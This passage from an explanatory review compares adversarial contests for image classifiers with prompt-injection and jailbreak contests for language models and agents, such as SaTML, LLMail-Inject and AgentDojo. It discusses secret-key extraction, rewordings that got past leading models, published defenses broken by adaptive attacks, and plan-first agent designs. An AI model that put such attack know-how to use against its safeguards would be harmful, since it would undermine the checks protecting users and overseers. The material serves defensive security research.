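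The SaTML contest had already tried something close to the hidden key. Success was easy to verify and the contest exposed weaknesses in every defense, but teams put much of their ingenuity into protecting or extracting six characters. Schwinn and colleagues concede that simplified tests can leave out the filters and monitoring that a real attacker has to get past in addition to the model. They also mention that people found simple rewordings that got past most leading models, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. But they argue that simple tests should complement realistic ones, not replace them.

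In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues doubted that outsiders would keep breaking published defenses as they had in image research, because language models cost so much to attack. Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defenses. But that team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so cost may still keep smaller groups from doing the same. Schwinn and colleagues promised to review their arguments after a year or more and invited opponents to take part.

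### What the image contests passed on

Some of the same people worked on both kinds of contest. Edoardo Debenedetti helped create RobustBench and later led the work on both the SaTML contest and AgentDojo. The SaTML rules required defenders to commit first and gave attackers time to study each defense, which the 2017 image competition had failed to do. LLMail-Inject's organizers told attackers about the defenses and then gave defenders a second turn. The organizers of the 2025 agent challenge planned a private leaderboard, updated through later contests, to keep developers from fitting their models to known attacks.

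Researchers who proposed defenses were slower to apply these lessons. Nasr and colleagues report that most tested their defenses on old lists of prompts or with general-purpose attacks not tailored to the defense, and consider this worse than the state of image research a decade earlier. Several defenses also relied on training with known attacks, although image researchers had found that such training fails against new attacks unless it keeps searching for the worst case.

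Experience with images also misled researchers. Nasr and colleagues write that researchers first treated language models like image classifiers and tried to repeat the success of gradient attacks. The resulting methods were slow, expensive and often weaker than expert humans. Critics of the image contests can fairly blame this on long specialization. But the norm ball itself is probably not the cause, because gradient attacks depend on continuous pixel values and would have dominated image research under most other limits too.

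Researchers also lost a useful check on their tests, the rule that an attack without a limit should always succeed. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check does not work for language models, because automated attacks can fail even without a limit. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a failed attack alone whether the model is strong or the test is weak.

The image contests did even less to prepare researchers for defenses that change the system around the model. Some agents decide on all their actions before they read any outside text, so planted instructions cannot add a new one. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their tests because attacks on them were certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The protection comes from the program's structure and, like a certified classifier's guarantee, does not depend on anyone's failure to find an attack. However, it limits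 what the agent can do, since many useful tasks require it to change its plan after reading something. Dziemian and colleagues recommend more work on such designs because attacks that beat the strongest models worked so widely on the others.
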